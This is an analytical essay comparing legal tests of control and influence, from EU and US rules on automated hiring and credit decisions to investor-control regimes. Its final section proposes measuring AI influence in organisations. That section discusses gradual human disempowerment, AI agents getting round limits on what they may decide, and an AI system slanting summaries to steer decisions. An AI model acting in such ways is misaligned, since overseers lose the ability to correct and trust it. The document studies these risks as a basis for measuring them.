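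The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the law easily by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. A company could also buy a score from someone else and claim to have made the decision itself.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

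The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint. She sued, and the Wiesbaden court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that it could, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan in almost all cases.

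The court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

SCHUFA had no right to refuse anyone a loan, and the banks were free to ignore its scores. Under the accounting standard IFRS 10, where power arises from rights, that would have been strong evidence that SCHUFA lacked control. The CJEU looked instead at what banks did with the scores. The supplier whose customer's managers drop any plan it dislikes would be more likely to be found in control under this approach than under most of the tests for investors.

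The judgment is less useful for measuring influence. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU took that finding from the Wiesbaden court and didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing on it "strongly". The finding also covered only poor scores, which worked like a veto because they nearly always led to a refusal. The CJEU didn't say that a good score secured the loan.

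### Explanations, and an attempt to rewrite Article 22

In February 2025 the CJEU decided a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency whose assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had applied, and that providing a complicated formula would not be enough. An adequate explanation might describe how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. That would show the customer which facts affected the score, but not how much the score influenced the phone company's decision.

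In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU rules on technology. The new text would have stated when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

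EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the national governments' first compromise text dropped the proposed change to Article 22. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained in June that the governments' approach to the package left too much interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had prompted the reform. Parliament and the governments must both agree before any of this becomes law. If they leave Article 22 unchanged, regulators and courts will have to decide case by case what "strongly" means.

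### New York's three kinds of reliance

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

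The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in its rules. A tool qualifies if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in any of these ways:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
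- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human's.

The last item describes the clearest evidence of influence in any of these laws, because a person had already reached a conclusion and the tool's output replaced it. Such cases will be rare if recruiters see the score before they form a view.

The item about weight is easy to get wrong, because a criterion's effect on a ranking depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its official weight. Suppose an employer marks applicants out of 100 on three criteria and gives 35 percent of the weight to an interview, 35 percent to work experience and 30 percent to an AI tool's score. The tool has the smallest weight, so the law seems not to apply. But suppose the marks for the interview and for experience all fall between 70 and 80, while the tool's scores range from 10 to 90. An applicant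 who gets 40 from the tool trails one who gets 90 by 0.30 × 50, or 15 points. She can make up at most 2 × 0.35 × 10, or 7 points, on the other two criteria, so the tool decides most of the ranking.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

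The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The study can't show that the roughly 95 percent of employers with no audit were breaking the law. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have sent its notices by email, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 firms that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. So few replies tell us little about the other firms, but they show how easily a firm can conclude that it is exempt.

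Each employer decides whether its tool falls under Local Law 144. It need not tell anyone how it decided, and if it decides the law doesn't apply, it files nothing. Two employers can use the same software and have different obligations if one says the score is its main criterion and the other says the score is one of several. Some of the notices the students found said only that the company did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to escape the law. One employer published an audit with a long explanation of why it didn't need one. Defence contractors also report on themselves, but they must at least answer the government's questions about foreign influence.

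Employers have a reason to choose the narrow reading. An audit that shows bias could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law, and Wright and colleagues note that such a suit could cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Of the 386 comparisons between groups in the published audits, only nine fell below the level that usually raises suspicion of discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

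Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by covering any tool that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer claims to use it. That would probably work better for finding bias, since a biased score is a concern even when it is only one of several criteria. But whether a tool was covered would no longer indicate how much it decides. The present rule rightly allows for the same software dominating one company's hiring and hardly mattering in another's, but it relies on each company's own account of how much the software matters.

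The number of public audits grew. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024 and had 44, which is still few for a city with so many employers.

### What the state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

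*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit. All of them had accepted that the law might apply to them, so even a perfect review would have missed every employer that had decided it did not.

The state auditors said the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had believed it lacked that power. The department agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It also promised more interviews and demonstrations of tools, which, unlike a published audit, could show how recruiters actually use a score. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources.

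This may be changing. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Most of the recent initiatives the firm describes concern pricing, subscriptions and customer service, so hiring tools may not be the department's first priority.

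### What a human must do under California's rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply when businesses above certain sizes make significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, work and health care. The rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025.

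Almost everything therefore depends on what counts as human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the conditions, all of which the reviewer must meet:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If a recruiter meets all three, the rules don't cover the tool. Otherwise, the business must explain the tool to applicants in advance, including what role any human plays. It must normally also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job are exempt from this second requirement, as long as they work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

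European data protection authorities had taken a similar position in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22. They said that a token gesture is not human involvement, and that the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. California also requires the reviewer to look at other information. A recruiter who sees only a score of 48 has no grounds for disagreeing with it, even if she has the authority to overrule it. IFRS 10 has a comparable rule for removal rights, which count only if the holder has the practical ability to use them.

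The conditions cover the reviewer and the review, but they don't set how long a review should take or how often the reviewer should disagree. A trained recruiter with full authority and 400 applications to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A regulator could well argue that she isn't analysing anything, but it would need evidence of how she works, most of which is inside the company. Knowing how often she departs from the tool would help, but a recruiter who never disagrees may be deferring to the tool or carefully checking a good one.

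### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. It covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that the system's output assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The output didn't have to actually change the outcome, just as the CFIUS definition of control includes power that is never used.

The law never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and it drew heavy industry criticism and a federal court challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the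 new law.

To fall under the new law, a tool must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law firm ZwillGen calls the standard somewhat narrower than the old one. The main difference seems to be that the output must now affect the result, where previously it only had to be capable of doing so.

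That is hard to prove for a single applicant. If the tool recommends rejection and the recruiter rejects her, the recruiter might have done so without the recommendation. In August 2026 the state attorney general's office asked for views on a low and a high threshold for what counts as more than trivial. Its October draft addressed the problem of proof with a rebuttable presumption, as the Federal Reserve does for investors in banks. The office would presume material influence if the tool's output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The employer could rebut this with evidence from the time, such as a record that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information, or that the employer applied a fixed cut-off to everyone.

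The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It argued that a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so a more accurate tool would trigger it more often. The Chamber also said the rule would weaken the incentive to have humans review decisions at all.

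The first point is correct, and it applies equally to the finding that banks almost always followed a poor SCHUFA score. A borrower with a poor score may also have a low income that the bank would have noticed anyway. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has it. The Chamber's point about incentives is weaker, because an employer that reviews applications independently and properly can use a record of that review to rebut the presumption, which gives it a reason to keep one.

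Comparing decisions made with and without the tool could help distinguish deferring to it from independently agreeing with it. Suppose recruiters who can't see the tool's score agree with it on 90 percent of applicants, and similar recruiters who can see it agree on 98 percent. The score then changed roughly 8 percent of the decisions, and possibly more if it also led some recruiters to decide against it. The 98 percent figure alone would greatly exaggerate the score's effect. None of these laws requires such a comparison.

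In California, a proper human review before the decision takes the tool outside the rules, while Colorado's "meaningful human review" is mainly something a person can request after a bad result. According to the Chamber, Colorado's statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, and the draft rules require more.

The rules were still proposals at the public hearing on October 26. Law360 reported that business groups asked for more time to comply. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups called for stronger rules.

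### One rejected applicant

Suppose a large company rejects an applicant for an analyst's job after an AI tool scores her 48 out of 100. The table shows whether each law would treat the tool as making the decision, influencing it enough to matter, or only giving advice. It doesn't account for where she lives, and it uses Colorado's draft rules. The answers for borderline cases are estimates, since no court has decided them.

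| How the company used the tool | EU Article 22 | New York City | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejected her and nobody read her application | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter glanced at the score and followed it, as she nearly always does | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The score had the most weight, but a trained recruiter read everything and could overrule it | Probably advice | Covered | Advice | Probably covered |
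| The score had the same weight as her experience and an interview, and the recruiter studied all three | Probably advice | Advice | Advice | Presumed covered, but the company could rebut this |
| The tool gave no score and only summarised her application for the recruiter | Probably advice, if the recruiter also looked at other relevant information | Advice | Advice, if the recruiter also looked at other relevant information | Probably advice |

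European law is unclear about the recruiter who glances at the score because the SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another. The court stressed that three parties were involved and that the bank could not explain the score. An employer that runs its own tool might argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to it, although the regulators' view that token human involvement isn't enough would weaken that argument.

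The laws differ most on the careful recruiter who gives the score the most weight. California lets the company treat the score as advice because a competent person could have rejected it. New York's test depends on the score's weight, so the recruiter's competence doesn't exempt the company. Colorado's test comes closest to measuring influence, while Article 22 and California's rules are nearer to tests of control. The tests differ partly because the laws have different consequences for companies. Article 22 prohibits most of the decisions it covers, so a wide definition would outlaw a lot of ordinary software. New York requires only an audit and some notices, so its law can more easily cover tools that a human could overrule.

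The summary in the last row may be the most important case for newer AI systems, which often write text for people to read rather than produce a number. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* expressly excludes tools that summarise or organise information for human review, as long as they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. New York's rule requires a simplified output, so it probably doesn't cover a page of prose. Yet a summary that leaves out the applicant's two years of relevant experience could damage her application as much as a score of 48. The recruiter would believe she had decided for herself, much as a board can vote freely on a list of options that someone else has already shortened. The best protection is a requirement to look at other relevant information, as in California's rules and the European guidelines,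 but it works only if the recruiter goes back to the application itself.

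## The same investment judged under the different tests

Suppose a foreign company buys 9 percent of the votes in an American chip designer and takes one of the eight seats on its board. The investor also supplies the designer with services worth 12 percent of the designer's annual expenses and can see its unpublished chip designs. The board can't dismiss the chief executive without the investor's consent.

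This example assumes facts that make every test apply. The investor also owns a bank, so the Federal Reserve needs to know whether the investor controls the designer. The designer holds a security clearance, makes export-controlled chips and does enough business in Britain to fall within the CMA's jurisdiction. The investor prepares its accounts under international standards. No regulator has ruled on such a deal, so conclusions marked "probably" are estimates.

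| Test | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Presumed control | The veto or the services, either of which is enough |
| CFIUS, control | Probably control | The veto |
| CFIUS, covered investment | Covered, if the veto does not give control | The board seat or the designs, either of which is enough |
| UK merger law | Probably material influence, but not de facto control | The veto, seat and services together |
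| Defence contractors | Probably under foreign influence, with a security control agreement as the remedy | The right to a board seat |
| IFRS 10 | No control | The other seven directors can run the business |
| IAS 28 | Probably significant influence, despite a stake below 20 percent | The board seat |

A chief executive whom the board can't remove without the investor's consent has a strong reason to keep the investor happy, even though the veto seems defensive because it can only keep someone in a job. The Federal Reserve treats the veto as a limiting contractual right under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings* (2023). CFIUS's closest example also involves a 9 percent holder, but that investor has other vetoes too, so the result under CFIUS's test is less certain here.

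For most foreign investors, it makes little difference whether CFIUS thinks the veto gives control, because CFIUS can review the deal either way. But if the investor were an excepted British company, only the control test would apply, so CFIUS could review the deal only if the veto gave the company control.

The services count differently in the banking and defence tests. The Federal Reserve counts the designer's expenses, so services worth 12 percent of them exceed its limit. The defence form has percentage thresholds for revenue and income from foreigners but none for spending. If the investor bought chips worth 12 percent of the designer's revenue instead of selling it services, it would exceed the thresholds in both tests.

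### Dropping the veto, then the shares

The investor now gives up its veto and cuts its services to 8 percent of the designer's expenses. Because it holds less than 10 percent of the votes, it moves directly from a presumption of control under the Federal Reserve's test to a presumption that it does not have control.

Next, the investor sells all its shares and gives up its board seat. It keeps the service contract, still worth 8 percent of expenses, and its access to the designs.

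| Test | Without the veto, and with services at 8 percent | Without shares or a seat as well |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Presumed not to control | Presumed not to control |
| CFIUS, control | Probably no control | No investment to review |
| CFIUS, covered investment | Covered, because of the seat and the designs | No investment to review |
| UK merger law | Doubtful | Doubtful, but still possible |
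| Defence contractors | Probably still a security control agreement, because of the seat | The designer must disclose the contract, and DCSA could require protective measures |
| IFRS 10 | No control | No control |
| IAS 28 | Probably significant influence, because of the seat | No investment to account for |

Once the shares are gone, only the British and defence tests are at all likely to produce a finding. The CFIUS result is the strangest. The foreign company can still see the designs, and that access was enough to make the original deal reviewable, but CFIUS can review only investments, so protecting the designs is now a matter for export controls.

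If the supplier owned no shares, it could account for 80 percent of the designer's spending without exceeding the Federal Reserve's limits on business between the two companies. To find control, the Board would have to show that the contract let the supplier direct or significantly influence the designer's core decisions.

The defence test still applies because DCSA starts with the classified information and considers any way a foreigner might reach it. On the Department of Defense form, the designer must identify every foreign supplier of a service that "substantially aids" its operations, even if the service is cheap and unrelated to government work. The remedies change when there are no shares to deal with. *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, suggests modifying or ending contracts, giving independent directors specific oversight duties,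 or showing that the company could survive financially without the foreign party.

In the UK, the answer would depend on how easily the designer could replace the services. If the designer could hire another firm next month, the CMA would probably find no material influence. If the supplier provided the only software the designer's engineers could use, 8 percent of expenses, or even 1 percent, might be enough.

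### Seven choices in designing a test

The results differ because lawmakers and regulators made different choices about what to count and what to do about it. The table lists seven of these choices, with IFRS 10 as the accounting test.

| Choice | Federal Reserve | CFIUS | UK merger law | Defence contractors | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does unused power count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the holder could use it in time |
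| Numbers or judgement? | Mostly numbers | Mostly judgement | Mostly judgement | Numbers for disclosure, judgement for the finding | Judgement |
| Is one factor enough? | Usually, on top of 5 percent of the votes | Yes, if there is an investment | Sometimes | DCSA weighs all the factors together | No, power and exposure to returns are both necessary |
| Whose dependence counts? | The target's | Hardly anyone's | The target's | The contractor's | The target's, as weak evidence |
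| Rights or conduct? | Mostly rights and amounts of business | Mostly rights | Both | Both | Rights first, then conduct |
| One review or continuing? | Continuing | One, unless rights change | One, unless control rises a level | Continuing | Continuing |
| What follows? | Supervision, or an end to the relationship | A review of the risk | A possible competition review | Protective measures | Combined accounts |

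All five regimes count unused power, though the defence regulation does so through odd wording. It requires a foreigner to exercise its power, but the foreigner can do so "prospectively", which under the regulation means being able to use the power without currently using it.

The outcome can depend on whether a regulator adds relationships together. After the investor drops its veto, its services are at 80 percent of the Federal Reserve's limit (8 divided by 10), and its share of the board seats is at 50 percent of the limit (12.5 divided by 25). The Federal Reserve compares each figure with its own limit, so neither triggers a presumption of control. If a regulator added the two percentages, the total would be 130 percent, and it might find control. None of these regulators uses such a formula, and it would be hard to justify treating a board seat and a service contract as amounts of the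 same thing. But the example shows that an investor can have several moderate sources of influence without exceeding any one limit.

The timing of a review matters most when a relationship grows. Suppose CFIUS clears the deal without the veto, and over the next two years the services rise from 8 to 12 percent of expenses under the same contract. The Federal Reserve would now presume control. The designer might have to update its defence form, and the investor's accountants would have to consider whether it had gained power. The CMA could treat the change as a merger if the investor had gained material influence for the first time. CFIUS could normally do nothing, because the investor had acquired no new rights.

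A positive finding means different things in different regimes, so one regulator can't safely rely on another's finding. The Federal Reserve does use an accounting finding when it presumes that a company controls any other company it consolidates. In 2019 it also asked whether to presume control when an investor uses the equity method, which is normally how accountants treat an investment that gives significant influence. Commenters objected that this would in practice lower the threshold for control from 25 percent of the votes to 20, and that accounting standards were designed for other purposes. The Board dropped the idea. If the Board had adopted it, the investor's single board seat might have been enough for a presumption of control.

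### Deals just below the threshold

When the investor dropped its veto and reduced its services, it gave up power, which is the purpose of the Federal Reserve's limits. But an investor can keep its power and change only what the regulator counts. In the original deal, the investor could sell shares with 4.1 percent of the votes and keep the veto, the board seat and all the services. With the remaining 4.9 percent, it would trigger none of the presumptions that depend on votes, and the Federal Reserve Board would have to overcome a statutory presumption against control. The sale would make little difference to the chief executive, who would still need the investor's support.

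CFIUS's test for covered investments is harder to avoid in this way because it has no minimum percentage. To avoid the test, the investor would have to give up its seat and its access to the designs. It could still receive news of the designer's progress, without technical details.

Takeover law provides some of the best evidence on how investors behave near a control threshold. In most developed countries, an investor who passes a certain share of the votes, usually about 30 percent, must offer to buy everyone else's shares at a fair price. This can be very expensive, so investors have a good reason to stay just below the threshold.

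*Does Mandatory Bid Rule Discourage Acquisitions above the Threshold?* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2024) examines privately negotiated purchases of at least 10 percent of a company, made above the market price, in 41 countries between 1985 and 2022. After countries adopted a mandatory bid rule, investors' holdings clustered just below the threshold. There was no such cluster in the 85 deals from before adoption, or in similar deals in the United States and South Korea, which have no such rule. The 85 earlier deals are too few to rule out a small cluster, but the comparison with the United States and South Korea makes the rule the most likely explanation.

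Lee and colleagues did not find that the rule significantly reduced an investor's chance of ending up above the threshold. Some investors who would have gone slightly over it apparently stopped just below, while those who wanted a much larger stake bought it anyway.

Investors can also time their purchases to lower the price of a mandatory offer. The offer must usually match the highest price the investor has paid in the past six months in Germany, or in the past year in the UK. Suppose an investor buys 29 million of a British company's 100 million shares at £10 each. It waits more than a year, during which the price falls, and then buys another 2 million at £7. It must now offer to buy the other 69 million shares, but at £7 each instead of £10. If everyone accepts, waiting has saved it £207 million.

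*How does the Mandatory Bid Rule Reshape Corporate Acquisition Deals?* (Gam, Kim and Lee, 2026) looks for this pattern in acquisitions from 1981 to 2023. It compares changes in deals in countries that adopted the rule with changes over the same period in countries that didn't. Among acquisitions made in several stages, the share in which the investor waited out the period and then crossed the threshold on cheaper terms rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. The time between purchases rose by about 75 percent.

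These cheap crossings were less common where the period was longer than 180 days. That is partly true by definition, because a purchase within the period can't count as a cheap crossing, but it also suggests that a regulator can discourage waiting by lengthening the period. The Federal Reserve's two-year presumption about former controllers works in a similar way.

The rule also did much of what its supporters wanted. Voluntary public offers, which let all shareholders sell, became 16 to 17 percentage points more common, and private deals became 13 to 19 points less common. Deals that crossed the threshold increased. This is compatible with the cluster that Lee and colleagues found, because they studied only private deals. Many investors seem to have responded by making a public offer, and a smaller group by stopping short of the threshold or waiting.

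In American merger law, the thresholds for antitrust review are based mainly on the size of a deal, and buyers adjust to those too. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found about 40 percent more mergers than expected just below the thresholds. These deals tended to include payments that depended on later events, or jobs for the target's managers after the sale, which give the parties more freedom to assign a low value to the deal. Afterwards, the buyers and their competitors had higher profit margins and charged more for the products they had in common, which suggests that some of the deals deserved a review.

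A threshold can miss harmful deals even when nobody manipulates their value. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied unreported purchases of public companies, whose value is hard to adjust. Compared with reported mergers, these purchases were followed by less research spending and fewer patents at both the buyers and their competitors. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (2024) found that a substantial number of deals escaped review only because the calculation left out the target's intangible capital. A chip designer's most valuable assets may well be intangible.

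These studies show that companies adjust deals to fit a numerical threshold when a lot of money depends on it. They don't show how often investors hold 4.9 percent of a bank to avoid the Federal Reserve's limits. The takeover thresholds are much higher, and the merger thresholds measure the size of a deal, not influence.

### Missed control and false alarms

Fixed thresholds lead regulators both to miss some investors who control a company and to find control in some relationships that are harmless. The Federal Reserve would miss the investor that kept its veto and sold down to 4.9 percent. It would also presume control by a 9 percent holder whose services make up 12 percent of the designer's expenses, even if the designer could easily buy them elsewhere.

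Any numerical threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. When the 2025 defence form halved its threshold for total foreign revenue (Holland & Knight, 2025), a contractor with 20 percent of its revenue from abroad had to change its answer from no to yes, even though its foreign customers had no more leverage over it than before.

An open standard lets the regulator consider how easily the designer could replace the services, or how much its chief executive fears the investor. It also makes mistakes harder to avoid when control is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 minority investors control the companies they invest in, and a regulator correctly judges 90 percent of the controllers and 90 percent of the other investors. It finds 18 of the 20 controllers but also wrongly finds control in 98 of the other 980 cases, so 98 of its 116 findings of control are wrong.

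Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a finding. The Department of Defense estimates that its form takes an average of 100 minutes to complete. If 98 harmless companies only had to fill it in, they would spend about 163 hours in total. If the investors in those 98 cases had to sell their shares, the regulator would need a much more accurate test.

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that they are predictable. Investors can work out whether an investment counts as control before they sign, and two investors with the same figures get the same treatment. Some commenters told the Federal Reserve that clearer rules would help banks raise capital faster. Fixed thresholds also let regulators rely less on testimony from people with a stake in the outcome.

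The best argument for case-by-case judgement is that, without a fixed threshold, companies can't structure an investment to fall just below one. The CMA wrote that there was "no 'bright line'" between the factors that give material influence and those that give de facto control. But its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took nearly fifteen months, and a regulator could not investigate thousands of small investments in the same way.

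It therefore makes sense to use low numerical thresholds to decide who must disclose a relationship, and judgement to decide whether that relationship amounts to control. The defence system works roughly this way. Companies have less reason to avoid a threshold that only requires them to file a form, and the regulator can save detailed investigations for cases that look serious. The weakness is that the regulator needs enough staff to follow up on what companies disclose, and DCSA has too few.

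## A control test for an AI system inside an organisation

An AI system could come to determine much of what an organisation does without anyone choosing to give it control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the main systems of society in small steps, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile AI, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe.

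Suppose the managers who phone their supplier before every big decision start asking an AI system instead, and drop the plans it rates poorly. The advice is good, profits rise and nobody complains. After a few years the managers are out of practice at judging plans themselves. If the advice then gets worse, perhaps after a software update, the first visible harm will come long after the managers stopped making the decisions. AI influence is the degree to which a system's outputs or actions determine what an organisation does, and a useful measure would have to detect it before any harm is visible.

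*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but it doesn't make measurement less useful. If companies measured AI influence the same way every year, the figures would help show whether people were losing influence at all.

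### The closest existing proposals

No regulator seems to apply the control tests for investors to AI systems, and nobody appears to have published a proposal to do so. The test below is therefore an illustration with no official standing, and no evidence supports the exact values of its thresholds.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It proposes measuring how autonomously AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) do research at the companies that build the most advanced models, and tracking what the agents may do without human approval. Each company would list the decisions it refuses to delegate, such as whether to begin a large training run or shut agents down. The proposal also includes counting the times agents got round those limits.

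*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which covers businesses in general, proposes estimating who or what really decides by analysing decision logs, mapping the networks inside an organisation and questioning people in a structured way. The paper presents this as a research agenda, not a validated result.

Both proposals would produce useful measurements. The tests for investors add rules about when several kinds of influence together justify a finding of control, and those rules are worth borrowing for AI systems.

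### AI systems on boards

A few companies have given AI systems a formal place on their boards. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) traces the practice to 2014, when the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures made a system called Vital the sixth member of its board.

In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, gave an AI system called Aiden Insight an observer's seat on its board. Fortune (2024) reported that IHC expected the system to analyse decades of business data and help the directors make better strategic decisions. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes the seat as non-voting. An investor's observer seat would not count towards the Federal Reserve's limits, but it could be enough for CFIUS to review an investment.

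Aiden Insight seems to do more than observe. IHC (2025) described it as working closely with the board and top executives and "executing strategic tasks". After a board meeting in late 2024, IHC announced that the system had recommended, among other things, deploying AI faster across key departments to cut costs. This may have been good advice, but a board that followed it would rely more on AI afterwards, whether or not the system had any preference about that.

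Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further. In October 2025, its *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as an independent digital board member with voting rights. SKAI analyses the board's decisions since 2008, along with regulations and other documents, and runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's companies. It took part in its first meeting that month, according to the fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

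The vote itself gives SKAI little power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, seven of them people. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, SKAI can affect the result only by turning a four-to-three majority into a tie. The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor has control at a quarter of the board's seats, twice SKAI's share.

The government can also remove SKAI because, as the fund's only shareholder, it can dismiss any board member early. It appointed SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis", according to *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a Kazakh railway company's draft document for a Hong Kong share listing.

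SKAI's access to the records could matter more than its vote. If directors rely on SKAI to tell them what the fund decided in 2012 and why, its account could shape all eight votes, and the directors might never notice if it left something out. A test that only counted seats would miss this influence and the far more common case of a system that has no seat but writes the board's briefing papers.

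### Translating the factors

Most of the ways an investor gains control have a counterpart for an AI system. The table lists a counterpart for each main factor, with something an organisation could measure.

| Factor for an investor | Counterpart for an AI system | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | A standing part in agendas, briefings or votes | Share of briefings for senior decisions that it drafts |
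| Access to information | What it reads, and what it filters for decision-makers | How often a check of the originals finds an important omission |
| Business dependence | Core work it does | Share of that work, and the time needed to replace the system |
| Vetoes | Approvals it can refuse | Share of refusals that staff can't quickly reverse |
| Management posts | Tasks it assigns and people it assesses | Share of staff whose tasks or ratings it sets without a manager's review |
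| Removal rights | Whether staff can switch it off and carry on | How long core services keep running in a trial shutdown |

Reading and filtering need separate measurements. A system that can read every file in a company creates a risk of leaks, which is why CFIUS treats access as a trigger. Filtering, or choosing which facts reach decision-makers, affects decisions directly. To measure it, a company could have staff compare 50 of the system's summaries with the original documents. Suppose four summaries left out a fact that would have changed the recommendation. If two omissions favoured going ahead and two favoured stopping, they are probably random errors. If all four left out a risk, the company should check a larger sample, because the system may be pushing the company's decisions in one direction.

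Automated systems often veto decisions, though few people call it that. For example, a fraud filter can block a payment, and a program can reject an engineer's code. A veto gives the system control if nobody can reverse it in time. If a supplier will cancel an order unless it is paid today, and staff can't overrule the filter until next week, the order is lost even if staff disagree with the filter.

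AI systems can also fill management roles in less obvious ways. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied people who work with decision systems and classified those systems as assistants, arbiters or managers. In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and workers told customers the outcome. A loan officer in that position no longer makes the decision, despite keeping the title. Other participants worked with automated scheduling. A system that decides who works which shift does part of a manager's job, even if it isn't on the organisation chart.

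A removal right matters only if the organisation can use it in practice, a principle that accounting rules already apply to fund managers. Almost any company can turn off a piece of software, but it is harder to know whether the work would continue afterwards. A trial shutdown of a day or a week would test this better than asking a manager's opinion.

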